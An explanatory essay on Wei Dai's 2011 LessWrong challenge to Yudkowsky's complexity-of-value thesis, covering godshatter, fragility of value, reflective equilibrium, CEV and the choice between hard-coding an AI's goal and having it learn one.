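# Wei Dai's "What's Wrong with Simplicity of Value?" and the complexity-of-value thesis

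## The thesis that human values are complex, and the argument from evolution

In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked a question on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. If a person's real values are the ones that person would endorse after long reflection, why think that they are complex? Without claiming that these values are simple, Dai was questioning the standard argument for complexity, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had drawn from evolutionary psychology.

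Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short list of rules captures them. Its fullest statement is Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, an entry on the reference site Arbital last edited in April 2016. *Complexity of value* presents the thesis as a step beyond orthogonality, the view that a system of any level of intelligence can pursue almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality alone would not make a good AI hard to build, because a developer could still type in the right goal if, contrary to the complexity thesis, it fitted into a few lines of code.

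### What "complex" means

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in a fixed programming language. For example, the 15-character Python command print("ab"*500) outputs a 1,000-character text in which "ab" repeats 500 times. If 8,000 coin flips determine the bits of a 1,000-byte string, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will output it, because the string has no pattern to exploit. The coin-flip string is therefore much more complex than the repeating text, although they are equally long. Changing the language shifts these lengths by at most a fixed amount (the length of a program that translates one language into the other), so the choice hardly matters for large objects.

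For values, the object is something like a function that takes in a possible future and returns how good it is. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay of November 2007, Yudkowsky granted that some finite description of all a person's judgments must exist, since the brain is finite, but denied that it is small. The essay describes a device that makes any specified outcome happen. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition reveals something else the owner cares about, such as her health or her state of mind, and the wish grows towards a complete record of the owner's morality. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky clarified that the point concerns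 what it takes to make an AI *want* the right things, and that he had never meant that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans value.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, so a fairly short program might, in principle, rerun evolutionary history until a species much like humanity appeared, and then read off its values. Yudkowsky excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. So the thesis is about goals that a developer could feasibly and acceptably run.

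### The godshatter argument

Yudkowsky's argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (November 2007) for expecting the description of human values to be long starts from the fact that natural selection has a single criterion. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies of itself. Selection would work against even steel skin if it reduced an animal's reproductive capacity by one percent. One might expect such a process to produce creatures with a single goal. They would eat because they knew that reproduction requires food, give up sweets once sweets became harmful, and have sex only to conceive.

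Yudkowsky accepted that a creature could in principle care only about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of gene copies an individual passes on through its own offspring and its relatives'. It would not even need hunger, as long as it knew that starving animals leave no young. But evolution had no practical way to build such a creature. Inclusive genetic fitness is an abstract concept that nobody held explicitly before the twentieth century, and an animal that tried to maximize it without detailed knowledge of biology would fail badly.

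Evolution could build brains that feel reward long before it could build brains that plan far ahead. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn puts on fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It foresees none of this and only has to find the food sweet. Over millions of years, genes came to produce brains with many such rewards, including ones for eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and having sex. Each was closely tied to behaviour and only distantly tied to reproduction.

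When human ancestors became able to reason about remote consequences, they used this ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. That was a much smaller change than rebuilding their whole motivation system around fitness, and natural selection cannot rewrite a design all at once as a programmer can.

Contraception is the clearest evidence of this outcome. Someone who cared about fitness as such would see no point in sex with a condom. Humans invented condoms and enjoy sex with them, because the pleasure does not depend on whether conception is likely. People also seek chocolate and recorded music whether or not these help them reproduce. Yudkowsky writes that evolution's one goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and he calls the shards "godshatter".

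The argument from evolution removes a reason to expect human values to be simple, but it does not show that they are complex. Fitness was the obvious candidate for a common root of all human desires, and humans do not value it. Their desires arose separately, as solutions to separate problems, so they need not reduce to one another. The LessWrong Wiki's older entry on the subject, *Complexity of value*, claims only that there is "no reason to expect" that the things people value for their own sake reduce to any one thing. The argument also concerns the drives that evolution left in people, and Dai would object that a drive need not be a value.

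### Frankena's list and the three sub-propositions

The Arbital entry supports the thesis differently, with evidence about what people seem to want. It cites the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, fairness in who gets what, achievement, freedom, peace, novelty and a good reputation.

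A sceptic might shorten the list by arguing that freedom is only a means to happiness, since free people tend to be happier. Yudkowsky's reply depends on how powerful the optimizer is. One that can only nudge the world may give people a little more freedom because it makes them a little happier. One that can choose among all possible ways of producing happiness will find it far more effective to create a very large number of brains, each set to maximum happiness, and none of those brains needs to be free. Anyone who objects to that future values something besides happiness. The same test applies to any attempt to reduce one value to another, because if we object when the best way of getting B leaves out A, we value A as more than a means to B.

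Yudkowsky divides the thesis into three sub-propositions. One of these, *intrinsic complexity*, is the claim that what we want consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He illustrates it with a developer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more, a human living in a simulation. The developer explains that friends should be real people, not illusions, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship a good one. At every stage the developer has to add something that the earlier answers did not contain.

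*Incompressibility* is the claim that attempts to reduce human values to an elegant principle fail. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce them to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to the compression of sensory information. *Fragility* is the claim that a slightly wrong specification of human values loses most of the value.

All three rest on a contrast between value and knowledge. Factual reasoning does seem to have a compact core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection for finding fruit and avoiding snakes gave humans enough of that core to develop general relativity much later. If value has no such core, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still go wrong on a problem unlike them.

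### The counting argument

Yudkowsky offers an argument for incompressibility that does not depend on examining each proposed principle in turn. There are fewer short programs than long strings, and each program outputs at most one string, so short programs cannot output every long string.

A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings. Compressing one of them to 990 bytes means finding a program of at most 7,920 bits that outputs it. There are only 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1 bit strings of that length or shorter, so fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹ of the 1,000-byte strings can be compressed that far, which is less than one in 6 × 10²³. The Arbital entry gives the bound as 1 in 1,024, which is true but much too weak, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the figure for a saving of ten bits, and ten bytes are eighty bits. Fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹¹⁹ of the strings can be compressed to ten bytes, about the length of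 a very terse moral principle.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a string drawn at random, with every string of that length equally likely, and most things people write down are not like that. English prose can be compressed to a fraction of its length. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. Applying the count to human values requires assuming that a full specification of them resembles a random draw, which is close to what the argument was supposed to show.

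The godshatter argument lends the assumption some support, since a long series of evolutionary accidents tends to leave arbitrary detail behind. But De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a "generative rational structure", so that an AI could infer some of a person's values from others and would not have to infer each one from behaviour. If so, a list of everything a person values contains a good deal of redundancy and does not resemble a random string. The thesis might still hold, because the values that generate the others could themselves require a long description. How long that description would be is an open question about human beings, and counting strings cannot answer it.

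Yudkowsky wrote that there is no central demonstration that every proposed simplification of human values must fail. He also wrote that establishing the complexity thesis first requires a definite account of what value is, such as reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting intuitions and principles to one another until none needs further change.

### Complexity is not fragility

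Fragility of value is the claim that optimizing for a slightly wrong version of our values can lose almost everything we value. Arbital lists it as part of the larger thesis, but it is a separate claim. The LessWrong Wiki compares it to dialing a telephone number, where someone who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach a person 90% similar to the friend they meant to call. A telephone number is short, so the example also shows that something can be fragile without being complex. Something can also be complex without being fragile, such as a large image of random speckle, where hardly anyone would notice if one pixel in every hundred changed.

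Yudkowsky introduced the word in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), where he wrote that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing again and again. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has all the feelings that humans enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky held that more than one possible omission would, on its own, remove almost all of the future's worth, but not that every omission would. These are thought experiments about an enormously powerful optimizer. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*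 (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which such a loss occurs.

The complexity of human values would matter much less to AI developers if value were not also fragile. Suppose an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes. If value fell off gently with error, a 950-byte version might secure 95% of it, and a sensible developer could settle for that or for something much shorter. On Yudkowsky's view, the 950 bytes may secure no value at all, for instance because the missing part required that somebody conscious be there to live the good life. Without fragility, the length of the exact goal does not imply that no short goal is good enough.

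### Hard-coding, value learning and CEV

Hard-coding means writing an AI's final goal directly into it. Value learning means having the AI infer what people value from data about them. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares on how one might build such a system. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) explains the idea with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a good sense in which Fred wants box B.

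If the thesis is right, hard-coding human values fails for the same reason that nobody can write out by hand a formal rule for recognizing cats in pictures: there are too many details to list in advance. Value learning and CEV don't require the programmer to list them. The code can be fairly short because it describes a procedure for finding the goal, and most of the information comes from the people whom the AI studies. The thesis is compatible with this approach. In the comments under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the entry's author explained that it is aimed at proposals to pick the one true goal and hard-code it, and that it does not count against CEV or learning from labelled data because they "add a level of indirection". *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011) recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further reflection,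 not as the finished goal.

The thesis also implies a problem for value learning, though a milder one. Labelled examples may not distinguish between two candidate goals that differ in 50 bytes out of 1,000, and if value is fragile, those 50 bytes could make the difference between a good outcome and a worthless one. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with a learned goal would also have to let its developers correct that goal once the AI was running.

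## The 2011 post and the dispute over which values count

Dai's question came out of a series of posts that Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, published on LessWrong in the summer of 2011. The LessWrong Wiki page *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists sixteen of them, on subjects from animal learning to self-deception. Much of the series is about the extent to which people have goals, and how much of their behavior is only habit and reflex.

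### A robot, a cookie and a jail sentence

Yvain's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) opens the series with a machine that sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at anything blue enough. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue, but it only has a program that produces much the same results in ordinary surroundings. When a grey projector throws a blue hologram in front of it, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and ignores the projector. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots at yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence doesn't change what it shoots at, because the program that fires the laser stays the same.

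Yvain thought that a good deal of human behaviour is like this, and used imaginary buttons to tell an urge from a preference. A dieter tempted by a cookie in front of him has only an urge. With no cookie in sight, he wouldn't want to press a button that teleported one into his stomach, and he would gladly press a button that removed the craving. A boy who wants to be an astronaut has something like a preference, because he would press a button that made him one and refuse a button that took the wish away.

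The last post, Yvain's *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), applies the idea to moral judgments. Someone asks Bob for a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000, and Bob says ten years. Later, when he has forgotten the question, he says five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. He repeats both answers when he hears the questions again, so they are stable. When he sees the two answers side by side, he could defend them, but more likely he says he must have been prejudiced and gives the larger theft the longer sentence.

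Yvain guesses that Bob imagines the crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and picks a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. A long equation could describe his answers, with terms for the thief's wealth, the sum stolen, Bob's hunger and whether the local sports team won lately. The equation might predict Bob perfectly, but it would horrify him, so Yvain is reluctant to call it Bob's preference. Yvain thinks Bob has several tendencies, some towards particular sentences and others towards consistency, fairness and compassion, and that Bob endorses the general ones more strongly, so he adjusts the sentences to fit them.

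Bob reaches reflective equilibrium when no further editing of this kind is necessary. The method comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats as standard, people also consider a wide range of rival principles and the arguments for them. Bob changed a judgment to suit a principle, but he could just as well drop a principle because what it implies about some case strikes him as plainly wrong. For Yvain, a tendency that has reached this equilibrium is about as close to a preference as people get.

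In Bob's case, reflection shortens the description because the terms for hunger and sport drop out, but reflection can also make a description longer. One commenter on the post pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet, and believed that violent crime really is worse. If Bob agrees, his considered rule needs a term for violence.

### Dai's argument

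Dai's post, which went up on 27 July 2011, used Yvain's distinction against the godshatter argument. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Evolution explains why our apparent values, the preferences that our present behaviour, feelings and statements suggest, are complex.
2. Our actual values may be our reflective values, the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium.
3. Reflection may lead us to discard most of our apparent values as mere behaviour.
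4. So the godshatter argument does not show that our actual values are complex.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims only about what may be true, which is enough to support the conclusion. Dai granted that apparent values are complex. He did not claim that reflective values are simple, only that he saw no particular reason, in evolutionary psychology or elsewhere, why they *must* be complex. To restore the argument, a defender has to show that most of the complexity would survive reflection, and explaining how our drives arose does not show that.

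Dai ended by suggesting that defenders of the thesis might be confident in it because of an intuition that we should turn as many of our behaviours as possible into preferences. Other people lack that intuition, and some feel strongly that values should be simple. Dai asked whether such people could be right that their own values are simple. He read the godshatter argument as applying to everyone, so it implied that they were making an objective mistake. Without that argument, he suggested in the comments, defenders might have to retreat to the claim that these people's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values.

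### Boredom and the burden of proof

The first commenter replied that complexity of value is about more than taste buds. The commenter asked whether Dai, given enough time to reflect, would discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent optimize him too hard, and was willing to bet that most people who say they want simple values would refuse to give these up.

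Dai said that he might discard boredom. He had it as an emotion and a behaviour, but he sometimes wished he were less easily bored, so he did not want to make it a preference as it stood. When he asked himself why a future of endlessly enjoyable repetition seemed bad, he found an aversion to things that look too easy. The only explanation he could think of was signalling, the wish to appear to be someone who likes a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that. Similarly, if he thought about sympathy for long enough, he could no longer see why he would keep it. He then decided that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words. A person has to *create* preferences out of intuitions, and so needs a reason to create each one but doesn't need a reason to leave one out.

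Much of Dai's reply depends on this shift in the burden of proof, which sets a stricter standard than reflective equilibrium is usually understood to set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement over whether the judgments a person starts with deserve some priority. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows a person to abandon them wholesale, as in a religious or political conversion. Neither requires a person to justify a judgment before it counts. Some philosophers do want to exclude unjustified beliefs from the start, but most defenders of the method object that this decides in advance what reflection is supposed to decide.

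Dai's demand for reasons is also hard to apply evenly. A reason for wanting one thing usually refers to something else one wants. If every desire needs such a reason before it counts as a value, no desire can be the first to count, which rules out pleasure as well as novelty. A person judged this way would have no values, rather than simple ones. Anyone who counts pleasure as a value without a reason is presuming in its favor, which Dai declined to do for boredom.

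The suspicion about signalling has a similar weakness, because where a desire comes from does not settle whether to keep it. Love of one's children also has an unflattering evolutionary explanation, and few parents love their children less after learning it. Dai has kept the suspicion, though, and later wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that morality is "in large part a status game" and that people rarely admit this because they would lose status by doing so.

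Still, some moral philosophers do discard intuitions because of where they came from. Peter Singer does so with the trolley problem, in which people react differently to pushing a large person off a footbridge and to diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills someone. He thinks the reactions differ because our ancestors could kill at close quarters for aeons, whereas trolleys are recent, and he sees no moral significance in that. Someone who agrees with him removes a distinction from their ethics. Some people therefore already do what step 3 of Dai's argument describes, but a few cases don't show that reflection would remove *most* of the complexity.

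A later commenter thought that reflection mostly ranks desires and seldom removes them. This commenter approved of writing a novel more than reading funny websites, and so disapproved of reading them when it interfered with the writing. After a good day's writing, the disapproval went away. This seems right for a large share of ordinary desires. People who wish they watched less television rarely wish they couldn't enjoy it, so the cookie example is a poor model for most of the desires that reflection would have to deal with.

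Even if everyone kept boredom, the complexity thesis would not immediately follow, because a simple rule might produce the liking for variety. *Against Against Boredom*, a later reply to the suggestion that we might edit boredom out of our lives, sketches a toy moral theory in which an agent tries to keep as many future states reachable as possible. This gives the agent a reason to avoid getting stuck in one experience, and the rule can be stated in a sentence. Taken literally, however, the rule counts two states as different if a single pixel differs between them. In an essay on boredom, Yudkowsky wrote that playing the same video game level with slightly different colours is just as repetitive. He also exempted breathing and the basic activity of thinking from boredom. A rule that drew these lines where humans draw them would be much longer.

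### The argument from rarity

One of Dai's critics tried to restate the godshatter argument so that it no longer depended on which drives evolution left behind. The critic argued that only a few of the very many possible values are simple. Humans would need a clean design governed by an explicit goal to have one of those few, but they have accidental complexity "in every joint". Expecting all the data in a brain to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner, with its molecules on a regular grid.

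Dai asked why all of that complexity should be relevant. Some of it surely isn't. A person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing it, and exactly how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling isn't part of what they want from life. A defender of the thesis would need to argue further that a substantial part of the complexity matters, even for people who would tend to discard it on reflection.

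The critic answered that this started from the wrong place, because simplicity is rare and a claim that something has a rare property needs strong evidence from the outset. The critic saw no more reason to take simple values seriously than to believe that the future should contain a perfect replica of the critic's 1995 self. A further reply in the thread questioned whether simplicity is rare, on the grounds that large classes of things, including much of mathematics, tend to be simple, so somebody has to show that minds do not belong to such a class.

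Like Yudkowsky's counting argument about strings, the argument from rarity assumes that we can treat a person's values as a random draw from a large pool. But whether an orderly result is improbable depends on the process that produces it. Although air molecules don't settle into a grid, the forces between water molecules pull them into one when a pond freezes. Parts of reflection also push values towards order. Bob wants his sentences to be consistent, and moral philosophers look for general principles that cover many cases.

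Nobody in the exchange showed how strong these forces are, and Yvain doubted that consistency should always take priority. His example was Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens an astronomically large harm unless you hand over $5. Multiplying the harm by even a tiny probability seems to imply that you should pay. Yvain would not pay, and he thought his commitment to consistency was the belief he was most likely to give up. So the critic's assumption is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know how reflection changes values, but it has little force against someone who thinks reflection simplifies them.

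### Desires that defend themselves

A different commenter thought it fairly likely that reflection would leave much of the complexity in place, because many desires are self-defending. A mother considering whether to stop caring about her children's safety would judge the proposal by her current values, see that her children would be less safe, and refuse. The wish for varied experiences works the same way, since a person who has it dislikes the idea of a life without variety. Yvain's buttons test for this property, and the wish to be an astronaut passes while the craving for a cookie fails.

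The commenter added that these desires are not much more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to act on, so the two are likely to "rise or fall together". Someone who dismisses the love of variety as an accident of evolution should ask why the same objection doesn't apply to pleasure.

The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, gives an account of human values that would help explain why they are hard to remove piece by piece. A friendship consists of many mental elements, including memories, expectations and feelings, that support each other. If someone lost every "mere model" of a friend and kept only the warm feeling on seeing them, the feeling might soon fade, with nothing to draw the person back into the old ways of being together. On this view, a reflecting person can't easily separate the real value in a friendship from the incidental psychology around it.

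Somebody objected in 2011 that many beliefs are self-protecting too, and that this is little reason to hold them. A conspiracy theory that explains away all contrary evidence is no more likely to be true because of this. The comparison works if there are moral facts that can make a value wrong. But Dai's argument defines a person's actual values as the ones they would endorse after reflection, so surviving reflection is the only test a desire must pass to count as one.

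This reply to Dai is the strongest objection to step 3, because it gives a reason to expect particular complex desires to last. But it doesn't work for everyone. A desire for simple values can also give someone a reason to keep it, and Dai had doubts about boredom and sympathy, the desires that were expected to last.

### Where different people end up

The commenter who had asked about boredom concluded from Dai's answer that if reflection means changing oneself repeatedly without restriction, its result depends heavily on where one begins. The commenter would start by strengthening the safeguards against simplifying any values, while Dai would start by weakening them, and a stupid person would "end up someplace stupid". The commenter therefore asked whether this idea of reflective equilibrium was almost useless.

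Dai agreed about the divergence and thought it went further. He thought two people could end up far apart by thinking alone if they began with different intuitions, especially about how to settle conflicts between intuitions. When Dai asked, the commenter confirmed that they considered the idea useless for building a safe AI. Dai still found it useful for showing that nobody had an argument that our actual values are complex. He shared another commenter's doubt that the equilibrium is unique or even well defined, but he was using it mainly as one example of what "actual values" might mean in contrast to "mere behaviour".

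Philosophers have made the same objection to Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different people may reach conflicting equilibria, as may one person at different times. Rawls allowed that the course of reflection could affect where it ends. In an experiment Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published in 2015, the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. If the order in which Bob considers two cases can change what he concludes, two people who start with the same intuitions may still reach different conclusions.

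If people would reach different values on reflection, the complexity thesis is weaker as a claim about human values in general. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky gets from complex drives to complex reflective values by assuming that people would, on reflection, want lives that are good in roughly the ways our evolved motives suggest. Dai thought this was a reasonable belief about the values Yudkowsky himself would settle on. Extending it to everyone relies on the psychological unity of humankind, the idea that all humans share the same basic mental machinery. But people with the same drives may still have different moral intuitions, and it seemed to Dai that reflecting on those intuitions made people's values diverge more than converge. Divergence is an equal problem for the claim that human values are simple, because whether values are simple or complex becomes a separate question for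 each person, and the answers may differ.

A later LessWrong exchange about negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering is the only thing worth doing for its own sake, illustrates such a difference. One participant asked a negative utilitarian whether theoretical simplicity was a major reason for holding the view, and remarked that people who gave simplicity more weight would probably find the view more attractive. The negative utilitarian answered "Partly, yes", and reported experiencing everything on Frankena's list, from friendship to adventure, but saw no way to rank these goods without a common measure, and used the prevention of suffering as that measure. Both participants were drawn to the same goods, but they differed in how much a theory's simplicity should count against that attraction, which is the kind of higher-level intuition that Dai expected to lead people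 to different conclusions. If the negative utilitarian would still hold the view after full reflection, then by the definition in step 2 that person's values are simpler than Frankena's list suggests, and the person is right to believe so.

### Occam's razor and the unsettled metaethics

One of Dai's critics doubted that the intuition for simple values would last. The critic thought people might lose it once they understood how human psychology makes some complicated things feel simple, and saw that the usual arguments for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, apply to facts and not to values.

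The critic has a point about the razor, since simplicity gives some protection against error. A theory with many adjustable parts can fit past observations by accident and then fail on new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Einstein's statement that science aims to cover the most empirical facts with the fewest hypotheses. But values make no predictions that new observations could refute. If a person cares about both friendship and beauty, dropping beauty from a list of their values makes the list shorter but not more accurate.

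However, someone could accept this argument and still prefer simple principles, if that preference never depended on a view about evidence. Some people may just want their ethics to be simple, as others want their lives to be varied. If they still want this after learning where Occam's razor applies, the preference has the same standing in their reflective equilibrium as anyone else's attachment to novelty. The critic's claim amounts to a prediction that most such people would change their minds.

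Arbital's *Complexity of value*, last edited almost five years after Dai's post, concedes part of his case. Yudkowsky wrote there that the thesis "can't be established definitely" without a settled metaethics, an account of what makes something valuable. Until then, the main support is that Frankena's list has more than one item and that many of the items seem to have no short definition. He wrote that the thesis says "the way things seem is the way they are" in this case. Dai had asked for an argument for that step from how our values seem to what they are.

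The Arbital entry also states the thesis in a form that is less vulnerable to Dai's objection: the thesis holds if there is no *reliably knowable* way to give an AI a short goal that achieves enough of what is valuable. If everyone's reflective values turned out to be simple, but nobody could tell in advance which simple values they were, this form of the thesis would still be true, because a developer would not know which short goal to give the AI.

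## Writing the goal down or having the AI work it out

Dai suggested on LessWrong in 2010 that a short goal might be good enough for an AI even if human values are complex. The next year, he questioned the argument for complexity.

### Values that scale and values that don't

In the 2010 post, Dai accepted the complexity thesis but warned against assuming that an AI with complex values must produce a complex future. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with orgasmium (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible). As long as the alien can't act on this desire, he is hard to tell from a human. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, it fills the universe with orgasmium, which is a simple outcome even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

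Dai thought that most human values, like the alien's, might not scale well with resources. Someone who owned a galaxy would soon have all the comfortable housing they could want, and would use the rest of the galaxy for whatever they still wanted more of. If only a few of our values can make use of that many resources, developers might write just those few into an AI by hand. People would then get almost everything they want without the risk of using an automated process to extract human values.

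Some invented numbers (not Dai's) show how much this depends on how values combine. Suppose each unit of resources spent on pleasure adds 1 point of value, without limit. Friendship is worth 1,000 points in all, and 100 units provide as much of it as anyone wants. With 1,000 units, the best plan puts 100 into friendship and 900 into pleasure, for 1,900 points. An AI that maximizes only pleasure gets 1,000 points, a loss of 47%. With a million units, the best plan is worth 1,000,900 points and the pleasure-only plan 1,000,000, so leaving out friendship loses 0.09%.

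If the two values multiply, pleasure counts in full when people have all the friendship they want and counts for nothing when they have none. With a million units, the best plan is worth 999,900 points. The pleasure-only plan is worth zero, however large the universe is. Several of Yudkowsky's examples of fragility have this form, including the one in which nobody is conscious to experience an otherwise good life. Dai noted that the AI would also need any value that interacts in this way with the ones that scale.

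Even when values add together, some have an upper limit but no lower limit. A person who wants less suffering may be fully satisfied once all suffering has ended, but the amount of suffering can grow with resources. If each unit of pleasure were worth 1 point but came with suffering that subtracted 2, an AI that ignored suffering and produced a million units of pleasure would bring the total to minus one million.

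Dai proposed weighing the loss from a short goal against the expected loss from mistakes in value extraction. If value extraction has a 1% chance of losing everything, its expected loss is 1%, about eleven times the 0.09% in the example. But a developer who chose the short goal for this reason would have to be more than 99% sure that the value of friendship doesn't scale. Dai didn't know which of his own values scale, and he hesitated to publish the idea because underestimating the complexity of value is arguably the greater danger.

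### If the answer might be simple

The 2011 post raised the possibility that the values we would endorse after reflection might be simple. One critic argued that this would make no practical difference, because if our values are simple but we don't know it, our state of knowledge about them is still complex, and that is what we have to give the AI. The critic asked why it matters which of the two we call "values".

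Dai answered that it affects which plans are worth pursuing. If the right answer is complex in the way the godshatter argument suggests, he could rule out any plan that ends with someone hard-coding it. He took this to be one of Yudkowsky's main arguments for CEV. But if the answer may be simple, people might find it and hard-code it within the next few decades, so CEV is no longer obviously the best approach.

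The critic is right about an AI that someone has to finish today, though uncertainty can sometimes be described briefly. A person torn equally between two short theories can state that uncertainty in one line, but an AI given only that line can never resolve it. Its designers would also have to tell it what counts as evidence for each theory, which is already close to value learning. The critic's point therefore favours an AI that can keep learning about the goal, even if the goal turns out to be simple.

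### The cheeseburger

The commenter who had asked Dai about boredom tried to avoid the word "values" and suggested that a safe AI needs a complex goal simply because most simple goals lead to futures we wouldn't want. Dai replied that he couldn't know this without knowing what he wanted. He said there might be no simple goal he would give a world-conquering AI right now, but perhaps he only needed more time to choose one.

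The commenter then asked about a more modest machine, one that produces a cheeseburger on request without burning up the world with nanotechnology or killing the neighbour's dog for meat. The commenter argued that this machine would need a lot of specific knowledge about humans, not just about cheeseburgers, and asked why an AI that solves the world's problems would need any less. The two discussed this privately, and Dai posted a four-point summary of his side.

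Dai began by doubting that the AI needs much knowledge of humans. Its goal could assign negative value to anything consequential that crosses a geographical boundary, except a cheeseburger. Most of the difficulty is in defining "consequential". Heat and sound cross any boundary, so the rule has to ignore small effects. If "small" means physically small, the rule permits a faint radio signal that persuades a stranger to do something terrible. If it means that people wouldn't mind, the AI needs the knowledge of humans that Dai hoped it could do without. The rule also permits a poisonous cheeseburger and doesn't protect a dog that has wandered inside the boundary.

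Dai's second, more general point was that when we can't easily think of a simple goal that solves a problem, this is only weak evidence that none exists, because there are so many goals short enough to write by hand. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ 100-byte programs, and people have examined only a tiny fraction of them. But having many candidates doesn't make it likely that one of them works. If an exact description of what we want takes 1,000 bytes and has no pattern, Yudkowsky's counting argument implies that almost certainly none of the 100-byte programs outputs it. Dai's point still holds because the description may have a pattern, and because a goal can be good enough without being exact.

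The failures so far are also stronger evidence than their number suggests. People have tried the candidates that seemed most promising, such as pleasure, and critics keep finding that they leave out something people care about. This is a reason to expect the next proposal to fail too, though a weaker one for someone like Dai, who doubts whether some of the things left out would matter to him on reflection.

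Third, Dai wanted an AI to get him what he "really" wanted, not just to solve particular problems. He found it plausible that what he really wanted takes less information to describe than an errand that must leave the rest of the world unchanged. For example, a safe order for a cheeseburger may have to mention dogs or neighbours, but a goal of maximizing pleasure doesn't. His last point restated his case against the godshatter argument.

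### Sixty years of utilitarianism

Another commenter argued that even theories known for being simple leave a lot open. Under utilitarianism, people should produce as much well-being as possible, but a programmer would need to know what counts as pain or pleasure. The programmer would also need to know whether an AI matters ten times as much if the number in its reward register is ten times as large, and whether a happy mind counts twice if two computers run identical copies of it. In a universe with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, the total well-being depends on the order in which one counts them.

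Changing any one of these choices can reverse the theory's recommendations. For example, a world of one billion people at a well-being of 10 ranks above a world of 100 billion people at 2 if the theory uses average well-being, but below it if the theory uses total well-being, because the second world's total is twenty times as large.

Dai replied that this makes all values complex and doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximizer. He conceded that it might still show that we are unlikely to get values right by hard-coding them. But someone who expected to endorse some form of utilitarianism on reflection might do better to work out exactly which form and hard-code it than to work out how to build CEV.

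The commenter pointed out that many utilitarians had worked on these issues for 60 years without much progress. Dai thought the problem was mostly disagreement, and that a person with firm intuitions needn't wait for everyone else to agree. But the commenter meant that nobody had produced a theory precise enough to code, even one that other people would reject. Existing theories have large gaps, which their supporters fill case by case with intuition.

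Dai replied that until recently utilitarians had little reason to be so precise, and that some of the problems were new. He added that science might help identify pain and pleasure. He also argued that extrapolating people's values is very hard too, so the difficulty of hard-coding doesn't settle which approach is better.

These are reasons not to treat 60 years of failure as proof, but they don't answer the commenter's point about accumulating errors. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten independent choices has a 35% chance of getting them all right. The commenter thought a utilitarian might reasonably drop the "coherent" part of CEV, which combines the wishes of different people, but should still want an AI to extrapolate at least the utilitarian's own views.

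Dai asked whether a person with no intuitions about some of these choices might reasonably count as indifferent to them. If so, no answer would be wrong and the odds would improve. This may be right for some choices, but a person can have no opinion about reward registers and still mind if an AI fills the galaxy with them instead of people.

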